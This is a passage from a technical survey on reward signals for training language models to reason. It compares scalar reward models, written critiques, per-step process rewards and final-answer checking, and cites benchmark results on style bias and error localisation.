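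Critiques clearly outperformed the scalar reward, but that reward was BLEU, a weak baseline that measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference text. An equation that adds two numbers instead of subtracting them still has most of the right symbols, so BLEU can score it quite highly. Paul and colleagues note that a reward based on human judgments might do better. REFINER's critic could also point out errors during the test, before the policy gave its final equation. Without this help, the smaller policy's lead over fine-tuning fell from 13.1 points to 5.7. The experiment shows that a small model can learn from precise feedback, but it provides little evidence of how critiques compare with a learned reward model.

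### Judging without writing

To reject the alarm-clock answer, a judge has to work out that the second bout has 12 rings and the third has 6. A language model applies a fixed number of layers to each token, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do in one pass. A judge that writes can put down the 12, read it back and halve it. A scalar reward model has to do these calculations in its internal state while it reads the solution. For example, the Qwen3-8B judge with fast and slow modes scored seven points higher on JudgeBench when it reasoned in text first.

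Writing first does not improve every aspect of judging, though. *Text2Grad* tests how well a judge can locate faults. GPT-4o annotated answers with a critique and a list of good and poor passages, and an 8B model learned to produce both. One version of the model learned from annotations that GPT-4o produced with step-by-step reasoning, and the other from annotations produced without it. In the table, precision is the share of tokens the judge marked as poor that were also poor in the reference annotations, and recall is the share of poor tokens in the reference annotations that the judge marked.

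| Task | Precision, with reasoning | Precision, without | Recall, with reasoning | Recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Open questions | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Reasoning made the judge more precise on all three tasks, but the judge also missed more faults on two of them. On code, the task closest to mathematics, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.77 with reasoning and 0.76 without. In direct comparisons on code, however, feedback from the judge with reasoning won 72% of the time and lost 21%.

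Even when a judge reasons in text, developers typically discard the reasoning and train the policy only on the final score, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* points out.

### Style as a shortcut

A reward model can learn to predict labels without finding errors if an easier feature, such as length, also predicts them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that annotators chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A judge that always picked the longer answer would therefore match those labels more often than chance.

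*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates style from correctness. One example uses Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation, which called this quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which is wrong. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the short wrong answer an almost 50% chance of being preferred to the correct one, and the longer wrong answer a 54% chance.

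The full test has 1,327 items on chat, safety, mathematics and code. In most categories GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising a stronger writer. Each of the 529 mathematics items pairs two solutions that GPT-4o sampled for the same problem, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. Each solution appears as a short summary, as detailed plain text, and as detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per item. A comparison is "easy" when the correct answer has the richer style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the incorrect answer has the richer style.

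| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model, a predecessor of Skywork-Reward-V2, had the best average of the nearly 40 models in the test. On the hard mathematics comparisons, it chose correctly only 28.4% of the time, usually scoring a wrong solution in a richer style above the correct one. Some of these choices may be defensible, because the short versions are summaries, and a summary of a correct solution may leave out steps that a strict marker would want to see. But that cannot explain why the same model did so much better when the style favoured the correct answer. SOLAR, a chat model whose word probabilities served as the score, showed the opposite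 bias.

Splitting the score into several numbers did not solve the problem. Nemotron rates correctness and verbosity separately, so its correctness score should not depend on length. Its scores distinguished good answers from bad ones on safety, but on mathematics and code the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

*Patterning in Practice* traces part of the bias to the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's results on *RM-Bench*, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones, and overall accuracy barely changed. The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers.

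Reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than trained on preference pairs, can also learn shortcuts. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested such models by having them choose among several solutions that a policy wrote for each problem. The researchers then hid the question from the reward model or replaced it with one from another problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four mathematics tests.

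| What the reward model read | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Solution and the wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% |

Removing the question from the smaller Skywork model's input lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. A judge given only "4 + 3×3 + 2×2 = 24" can detect that the sum should be 17, but it can't detect that 3×3 misreads the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question.

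Their results support the weaker claim that reward models do compare the question and the solution, but can get most of their results without doing so. Selection with the smaller Skywork model improved accuracy by only 2.1 points, so hiding the question could not have removed much of a gain. With the Llama model, hiding the question removed 3 of the 10.4 points gained. Many solutions also restate the problem, as the alarm-clock answer does, so a judge can recover much of a missing question. But showing the wrong question removed almost all the benefit of selection with the larger Skywork model and all of it with the Llama model, which would not happen if these models ignored the question.

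### One score for every token

Suppose that the reward model does catch the error and gives the answer a low score. The policy still has to learn which tokens to avoid. In its basic form, the update for one answer follows the gradient

A · Σₜ ∇ log π( yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎ )

where yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it, and A, the advantage, is how far the answer's score lies above or below what the policy normally achieves. The same A multiplies every term. If an answer has 200 tokens, of which 20 form a wrong step, a negative A pushes down the probability of all 200. Nine tenths of the tokens it discourages are sound.

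The problem is less serious over many answers. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, all with the same correct opening, and four of them go wrong later. With advantages of +1 for the right solutions and −1 for the wrong ones, the updates to the opening's probability cancel out. A wrong step that occurs only in failed solutions is penalized every time. Training can therefore identify the faulty step statistically, but it needs many samples, and it will also penalize a sound step that happens to appear mostly in failed solutions.

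Averaging also fails when every solution is wrong. Common methods compute a solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own, so eight failures that score zero all get an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main opportunity for critiques, because a critic can still point to the first error in each attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the problem persists even when a few attempts succeed. The updates from those successes may all change the model's internal representation in nearly the same direction, which makes other useful changes hard to learn. Text feedback can provide updates in some of the other directions.

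*Text2Grad* replaces the single A with a value for each token. Its reward model writes a critique and lists the good and poor passages. Tokens in good passages get +1, tokens in poor ones get −1, and the rest get 0. In the 200-token example, training with an accurate critique would then lower the probability of only the 20 wrong tokens. The full method also estimates how each token affects later rewards, so the tokens before the error receive part of the penalty.

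Wang, Wang and colleagues also calculate how much more weight feedback has when it arrives earlier in the answer. Their training algorithm discounts rewards by about 5% per token as it passes them back through the answer, so feedback on a token 20 places before the end has 0.95⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.8 times the weight it would have if it arrived only at the end. They describe this as making the feedback nearly three times as effective, but the calculation compares weights and doesn't measure learning. It also assumes that the critique marks the right passage.

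### A theory of learning from feedback

Tayal and colleagues list the lack of formal guarantees as one of the field's open problems. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) provides some. In its setting, an agent tries an action, receives feedback in words and tries again. Each action has a reward, but the agent never sees it. The paper measures failure by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best action.

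The agent learns by eliminating hypotheses. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the rewards and the feedback. For a mathematics problem it could be a complete solution with a guide to marking partial answers. The theory makes three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out how good any action would be.
- The agent can tell how well a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis.
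- The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The true hypothesis must also be among those the agent considers.

How quickly the agent can learn depends on how many hypotheses each piece of feedback rules out. Xu, Nie and colleagues measure this with the "transfer eluder dimension", the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. They calculate it for an agent that has to find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, with S possible versions of each step. The last column of the table applies their formulas to ten steps with four versions each. The formulas give only orders of growth, so these figures are not exact numbers of attempts.

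| Feedback | Growth of the dimension | L = 10, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 1,048,576 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

Suppose an agent is solving a problem in which each step has four possible versions. If it learns only whether the whole solution is right, it may have to try every combination. If it learns where the first error is, it can try versions of step one until the first error appears in a later step, then keep that version and move on to step two. If it receives a correction, it doesn't need to try the four versions of that step.

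More generally, Xu, Nie and colleagues prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is never harder than learning from the reward if the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as the reward does. They also prove that the regret of their algorithm, HELiX, grows with the number of attempts T no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the dimension stays finite. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension, so more informative feedback gives a better guarantee.

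The theory covers an agent that repeatedly attempts one problem and can refer back to earlier feedback. It does not cover RLHF, which changes a policy's weights over thousands of problems. The experiments, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, compare HELiX with simpler prompting on the same kind of feedback, so they do not compare verbal feedback with scores. The dimension can also be a poor guide to difficulty, because it can be infinite for an easy problem, such as one in which the feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards of the others.

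The guarantee also depends on the quality of the feedback. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite. Random errors in otherwise good feedback don't necessarily break the guarantee, because the true hypothesis can still fit best on average. Systematic errors can break it. For example, if a critic always accepted 3×3 as the reading of "three times as long", a wrong hypothesis would fit its feedback best, and more feedback would strengthen the mistake.

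In REFINER, Paul and colleagues tested how random errors in a critic's feedback affect the policy model. They started with a perfect critic, which was given the correct equation, and replaced some of its feedback with random comments. Replacing up to half of the feedback during training did no measurable harm, and when more than three quarters was replaced, the policy learned to ignore the critic. Random comments did more damage during testing. A policy trained on perfect feedback did worse with a critic that was random a quarter of the time than with REFINER's ordinary trained critic, and the critic did significant harm once more than half of its comments were random. Paul and colleagues did not test a critic that consistently misses the same kind of error.

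### Which losses come from the number

Most of the five losses are not caused by the score itself. An annotator who skips the reasoning steps will give poor feedback in either format. A judge can write out its reasoning before giving a score, as generative reward models do. The preference for a rich style depends on the training data, and *Patterning in Practice* reduced it without changing the output format. A critic trained on unchecked critiques could pick up the same preference.

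The feedback's format contributes to the missing reason in the label and the even spread of blame over the tokens, but the main cause is that the whole answer gets only one number. Ten accurate step scores locate the first error just as well as a sentence would, and *Text2Grad* converts each critique into numbers before it updates the policy. In the ten-step example, knowing the error's position reduces the dimension from about a million to 40, and a process reward model could supply that position. Reducing it further, from 40 to 10, requires the correction, such as the 3×4 that should replace 3×3, which ordinary quality scores do not contain.

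## The case for keeping scores and improving them

The argument for keeping scores is that most failures of reward models come from poor labels and from judging without written reasoning, and developers can fix both while still using a number as the output. The usual training algorithms also ultimately need numbers, which is why *Text2Grad* converts its critiques into token values, whereas a conventional reward model produces a number in a single pass. Supporters can point to better preference data, reward models that write out their reasoning before they score, and models that score each part of an answer.

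### Better preference data

Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2 starting from 40 million preference pairs in more than 40 public collections. Pooling such data does not help by itself. When they trained a separate reward model on each popular collection, the best one averaged 69.4 over seven tests, and a model trained on all the collections together averaged 68.9.

In their curation, language models first noted what kind of task each pair involved, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want and how an annotator should decide. People then checked a small share of the labels against these notes. They could search the web, have code run and consult other language models, but they had to make the final judgment themselves.

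The human-checked pairs were used to test a reward model trained on pairs that language models had labelled. For each checked pair that the reward model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right with probability p, the system fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 led to three. A panel of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs, concentrated where the reward model was weakest.

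An automatic filter processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs. The filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and at least one other judge, either the best earlier reward model or the panel. It also kept pairs that the language models relabelled, for a total of about 26 million. When people judged random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

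On *RM-Bench*, which separates style from correctness, Wu and colleagues list an earlier 8B Skywork model at 72.1% and the V2 model at 82.6%. Better data may not explain the whole difference, because the base model also changed, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues also trained a V2 model on Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 92.8%. Their table puts the earlier model at 64.7% instead of 72.1%, but on either figure the new data added more than 20 points with the base model unchanged. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5%. The base model still matters a great deal, since the two V2 models were trained on the same pairs but scored ten points apart, a gap about as large as the improvement in Wu and colleagues' list.

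Only 7.5% of these pairs involved mathematics, and another 2.2% covered other reasoning tasks, but mathematics scores still improved. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the original Llama-based Skywork model scored 62.8% and its V2 counterpart 77.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge, scored 81.1%.

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on the complaint that annotators don't check the steps. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added data that people had curated under three sets of conditions.

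| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with descriptions of the task and the qualities wanted | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before curation, so ordinary annotation may have added nothing, but checking with tools did help. Language models alone could not replace this work. After eight rounds, an early version of the pipeline averaged 83 with human guidance and between 74 and 75 without it. The human effort was modest for a dataset of this size. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

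The improvement also carried over to training, at least for general chat. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against several reward models and averaged its results on four tests of open-ended requests. The policy scored 33.2 before reinforcement learning. Training it against an earlier 8B Skywork model lowered that score to 31.6, while training it against the Llama-based V2 model instead raised it to 40.9.

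The main objection is that this method still relies on written reasoning to produce its labels. The panel included models that reason at length and search the web, and the scalar model learned to predict the panel's verdicts. The scalar model scored higher than the panel on *RM-Bench*, with 92.8% to 89.0%. The panel did better on correctness, scoring 89.6% on PPE Correctness and 87.8% on JudgeBench, compared with 83.4% and 80.0% for the scalar model. A single pass can therefore reproduce many of the verdicts that a panel of judges reaches through written reasoning, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it still misses some wrong answers that the panel catches.

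### Steadier rankings, but of style

A good judge should also give the same verdict when a user rephrases the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this along with the ability to follow a user's stated preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to fit each answer. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. A judge counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three wordings.

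| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer separately | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

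The scalar model matched the accuracy of a generative judge almost 30 times its size and was far more consistent, at 58% to 16%. Some of the consistency gap arises because the large model had to rank all four answers at once. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and a small change in wording can easily alter one position. When the same model scored each answer separately, its consistency rose to 40%, but its accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Both large models were also general-purpose models working from a prompt, whereas the Skywork model had been trained for this kind of comparison.

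More importantly for catching flawed reasoning, *RMGAP* varies the style of answers, not their correctness. Zhou and Li checked the math answers against known solutions and ran the code, so all four answers to a reasoning task are meant to be right. A judge could get a perfect score without being able to detect that 3×3 should be 3×4. Consistency is useful in training because a reward that changes with a prompt's wording adds noise, but a consistent judge can still overlook the same error every time.

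### Writing a critique before scoring

A reward model can write a critique and then use it to compute a score. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, CLoud. Unlike a standard reward model, CLoud keeps the layer that predicts the next word as well as the one that returns a score. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it first writes a critique c and then computes a score r(x, y, c).

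The training took three steps. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, wrote a critique of both answers in each preference pair, and the future reward model learned to imitate these critiques. The model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and these replaced the teacher's in the dataset. Finally it learned to score, using the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻) ) + λ · L_critique

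where the plus signs mark the chosen answer and its critique and the minus signs mark the rejected ones. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second, L_critique, is the ordinary next-word loss on the critiques, and it keeps the model from losing its ability to write them. The constant λ sets its weight.

On RewardBench, CLoud's average pairwise accuracy was 4.65 points higher than a classic reward model's at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion, with gains in every category, including reasoning. These gains depended on training the scoring layer on the model's own critiques instead of the teacher's. When Ankner and colleagues used the teacher's critiques, the averages dropped by 5.60 and 3.03 points, because the scoring layer had learned from better critiques than the model could produce. The 8B model's drop was larger than its entire gain, so it would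 have done better without any critiques.

Writing more critiques gave little further benefit. Ankner and colleagues had the model write as many as 16 critiques of an answer and averaged the resulting scores. This raised accuracy on reasoning by at most 0.70 points and had no clear effect on other categories. Within reasoning, accuracy improved consistently only for answers of about one or two steps, and for longer answers it fell once there were more than eight critiques. If a model tends to overlook the same step each time it reads a long solution, averaging its critiques won't help.

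The CLoud comparison does not quite isolate the effect of writing critiques, because CLoud learned from critiques by a 405B model that the classic reward model never saw. The SELF experiment had the same problem. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Critic-RM, which does not use a stronger teacher. The model writes several critiques of each answer in the preference data and ends each with a grade. The developers keep only critiques whose grades agree with the human preference. For example, they can keep a critique that gives the chosen answer 8 and one that gives the rejected answer 5, but they discard both if the grades are reversed. Further steps summarise or rank the remaining critiques to improve their quality.

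A model benefits from seeing many varied critiques but quickly overfits when it learns to score, so Yu and colleagues put most of the training weight on writing critiques at first and gradually shift it to the reward. They report accuracy 3.7% to 7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and prompted judges. Critic-RM needs no labels beyond the preferences, so this gain cannot come from a stronger teacher's knowledge. One weakness of the grade filter is that a critique with the right grade passes even if it places the error in the wrong step. GPT-4's incomplete critique of the alarm-clock answer would also pass.

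### Training the reasoning to improve the score

Copying selected critiques teaches a model to write text that looks like good criticism, which may or may not help it to score. LatentRM, from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trains the text for its effect on the score. One copy of a language model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, sets out criteria and evaluates each answer in writing. Another copy, fitted with a scoring layer, reads everything and returns a number for each answer. Training maximises

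E[ log p(y | x, z) ]

where x is the prompt with its answers, z is the written reasoning, y is the correct ranking, and p is the probability that the scores assign to that ranking. The average runs over the reasoning that the writer produces.

For each example, the writer produces eight versions of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes a version more likely if it led to a better prediction than average, measured by the logarithm of the probability the scorer gives the correct ranking. With only two versions, for instance, the scorer might give the correct ranking a probability of 0.8 after reading the first and 0.5 after reading the second. The logarithms are −0.22 and −0.69, and their average is −0.46. Training therefore encourages the first version with a weight of about 0.24 and discourages the second by the same amount. The scorer learns from the correct ranking at the same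 time, much as an ordinary reward model does.

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM and a plain scalar model from the same 4B version of Qwen3, on the same 43,201 examples. They also tested the base model, without any reward training, as a judge that reasons in writing. Wu and colleagues' judge has fast and slow modes, which allow a second comparison. The table shows accuracy on *RM-Bench* by category.

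| Category | Scalar model, 4B | Base model reasoning in text, 4B | LatentRM, 4B | Fast mode, 8B | Slow mode, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.9% | 69.6% | 78.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Mathematics | 71.1% | 85.0% | 90.9% | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Code | 65.0% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Safety | 94.8% | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Average | 75.7% | 77.8% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The largest gain by far was in mathematics, where LatentRM scored almost 20 points higher than the scalar model. The untrained judge had already gained 14 of those points just by reasoning in text. The comparison is a little unfair to the scalar model, which scored each answer separately, while the writing judges saw the competing answers side by side. When two solutions disagree at some step, the judge has a hint about where to look. However, both of Wu and colleagues' modes see both answers, and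 the slow mode still gained 13.7 points in mathematics. Some of that gain may come from practice at reasoning, because the slow mode had a further round of reinforcement learning.

The benefit was less consistent outside mathematics. On JudgeBench, the slow mode raised the 8B model's accuracy from 58.6% to 77.6% on reasoning problems and from 67.9% to 81.0% on programming, but accuracy on knowledge questions fell slightly, from 62.6% to 61.9%. On PPE Correctness, LatentRM beat the scalar model by 92.7% to 76.1% in mathematics and by 70.0% to 58.4% in graduate-level science, but scored lower, 55.4% to 64.1%, at judging whether an answer had followed precise instructions. Working out an intermediate result in writing helps when the judgment depends on that result, but it doesn't supply facts the model lacks. Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to abandon a correct first judgment.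 Wu and colleagues found that the slow mode corrected the fast one on 12.0% of RM-Bench cases and overturned a correct verdict on 4.2%, compared with 25.7% and 18.1% on JudgeBench.

Better data and written reasoning can be compared on *RM-Bench* because Skywork-Reward-V2 and Wu and colleagues' larger judge share the Qwen3-8B base. The scalar Skywork model, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 82.6%. Wu and colleagues' judge, trained on 20,000 examples, scored 80.3% in its fast mode and 88.2% in its slow mode. Written reasoning helped more here than training on a thousand times as much data, although the Llama-based Skywork model, which writes no reasoning, scored highest at 92.8%.

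Lee and colleagues also tested a purely generative judge, which was trained to write its scores as part of the text. It matched LatentRM's 90.9% on the mathematics part of *RM-Bench*, but averaged 64.0% on PPE Correctness, compared with 72.1% for LatentRM. A scoring layer therefore seems to preserve some information that is lost in a written grade. Most of the advantage did not depend on LatentRM's special training objective, since a version that trained the writer and the scorer towards separate goals averaged 71.9%. Each method was trained only once, so the 0.2-point difference between these two versions is too small to be meaningful.

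In a short RLHF experiment, a separate language model compared answers from policies trained with LatentRM, the scalar model and the generative judge. After a correction for length, the LatentRM policy had a win rate of 58.5% against the scalar model's policy and 51.5% against the generative judge's policy, which is close to a tie.

The extra writing is slow. The 8B judge took about 0.12 seconds for a fast verdict and 27 seconds for a slow one, and RLHF may need millions of verdicts. Wu and colleagues reduce the extra writing by letting the model reason only when its fast verdict is uncertain, meaning that the probabilities of the two possible verdicts are close together and some probability has gone to irrelevant words. This used 22.5% fewer tokens, with no loss of average accuracy. Of the 1,523 fast-mode errors that the slow mode would have corrected, the rule sent 1,459 on for reasoning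 and missed 64 that the model had made with confidence.

Advocates of critiques can fairly claim these results as support, since the models improved by writing critiques. The two sides still disagree about whether the policy should receive the text or only the number. In such a system, the text may also explain the number poorly. LatentRM's training rewards reasoning that helps the scorer predict the ranking, whether or not each statement in it is true. Lee and colleagues found that the scorer often ranked answers correctly even when the grades in the written reasoning put them in the wrong order. They regard this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but a developer who reads the critique to find out why an answer scored badly may be misled.

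### A score for each part

A single score per answer spreads the blame over every token, however carefully the judge reasons. One remedy is to score parts of the answer separately. Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced an early example outside mathematics, Fine-Grained RLHF, in 2023. Their annotators marked the faulty passages in paragraph-long answers and labelled the type of each fault. The developers then trained three reward models. One scored phrases for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. During training, the policy received each score at the end of the passage it applied to, and the developers could adjust the balance between the three. The resulting answers were better than those from RLHF with a single preference score. The policies were small by current standards,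 so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the design gave the policy information about both the location and the type of an error without written feedback.

Process reward models apply the same idea to the steps of a solution. They are simple to train once the steps have labels, but getting those labels is hard.

Human annotators can supply the step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first error, which produced about 800,000 labels. The resulting model then chose among many solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH, a set of competition math problems. Its choices had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model. The two models had different training data, so the gap is not purely an effect of scoring steps. Human labels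 are also slow and expensive to collect.

The alternative is to estimate how often a step leads to a correct answer. A language model completes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight continuations from the alarm-clock answer's opening sentence reach 22, that step gets a label of 0.75. If only one of eight corrects the mistake after "4 + 3×3", that step gets 0.125. Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues published in 2023, can use this share directly or apply a cruder rule that labels a step as good if any continuation succeeds. The cruder rule would accept 3×3 because one continuation recovered.

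These labels need no annotators, but they measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. If the model succeeds from a sound step only 20% of the time because the rest of the problem is hard, all eight attempts will fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the sound step will get the lowest possible score. If it recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one of the eight attempts will succeed about 34% of the time. The last step has nothing after it to complete, so its label depends only on whether the answer is right. In the solution 4 + 3×3 + 3×3 = 22, the final step would count as perfect. Labeling a ten-step solution also takes 72 continuations, eight for each step except the last.

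To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores, and the best rule depends on what the scores mean. Suppose a model trained on human labels gives four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.90, because the third step is wrong and the fourth follows validly from it. The solution would pass if judged by its last score, but fail if judged by the minimum, 0.10, or by the product of all four, about 0.08. If the scores instead estimate the chance of eventual success, they should stay low after the mistake, for example 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.05. The last score then reflects all the earlier steps, though it is much the same as an outcome reward model's score. Using the last score also allows a solution that goes wrong and later recovers to rank highly, whereas using the minimum does not.

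Taking the minimum has its own drawback, because the chance of wrongly flagging a sound solution grows with the number of steps. Suppose the model wrongly scores a sound step below 0.5 in 5% of cases, independently of the other steps. It will flag 40% of sound ten-step solutions and 64% of sound twenty-step ones. Process reward models vary widely in how well they find errors, and scoring every step is an improvement only if most of the scores are right.

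Advocates of critiques reply that even an accurate step score locates an error without explaining it. A score of 0.07 for the second sentence of the alarm-clock answer makes the policy less likely to write 3×3 but does not favour 3×4 over other replacements. Suppose the policy gives 3×3 a probability of 90%, 3 + 4 a probability of 8%, and the correct 3×4 only 2%. If training cuts the first to 50% and the others grow in proportion, 3 + 4 rises to 40% and 3×4 to 10%. When the policy avoids the old mistake, it usually makes a different one. More samples and scores can correct this too, provided the policy sometimes writes 3×4. A critique containing the words "the second bout has 12 rings" provides the correction at once. Yu and colleagues give some evidence that such text is useful, since Critic-RM's critiques improved accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2% when a model used them to correct flawed reasoning.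 Critic-RM already writes these critiques to produce its score, but a policy trained on the score alone does not receive them.

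## The case for checking final answers, and the wrong steps it lets through

Scores and critiques both come from models that can be wrong. When a problem has a known answer, checking the final answer doesn't require such a model. Supporters of answer checking argue that it also improves reasoning, because a policy that reasons badly rarely reaches the right answer and so rarely earns the reward.

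Answer checking also requires little labeling, which Uesato and colleagues put at one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. It can even work where few people could judge the steps. In chip design, their example, a program can measure a layout's area and power use, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise.

### Why sound reasoning should win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn the argument into a theorem. Let α be the probability that a solution with sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and p the share of the policy's solutions that are sound. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

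μ = pα + (1 − p)β

GRPO is one of the common methods that measure a solution's advantage against its group's average. It also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more probable on average. Suppose a quarter of the solutions are sound, and that sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and unsound reasoning 20% (β = 0.2). The average reward is then 0.375, and the average advantage is about +1.08 for sound solutions and −0.36 for unsound ones.

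In this example, 40% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each gets the same advantage as a sound solution, +1.29. The theorem still holds because many more unsound solutions fail. But it treats all unsound reasoning as one category. A particular shortcut that reached the right answer 80% of the time would have an average advantage of about +0.88, so training would reinforce it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases can lead to right answers for wrong reasons, and that answer checking may then strengthen those biases.

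Training also stops discouraging unsound reasoning when every solution in a group reaches the right answer, because all the advantages are then zero.

To test the theory, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answer rewards. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. The original model catches up on this measure when given enough attempts, so other researchers had suspected that answer rewards add no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if a language model also accepted the reasoning behind it. Under this stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The benefit was less clear on two easier tests and absent on a third test that includes many physics problems.

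They also repeated the training themselves. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the policy answered nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. Vanishing advantages could explain this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

### Whether the policy needs step labels

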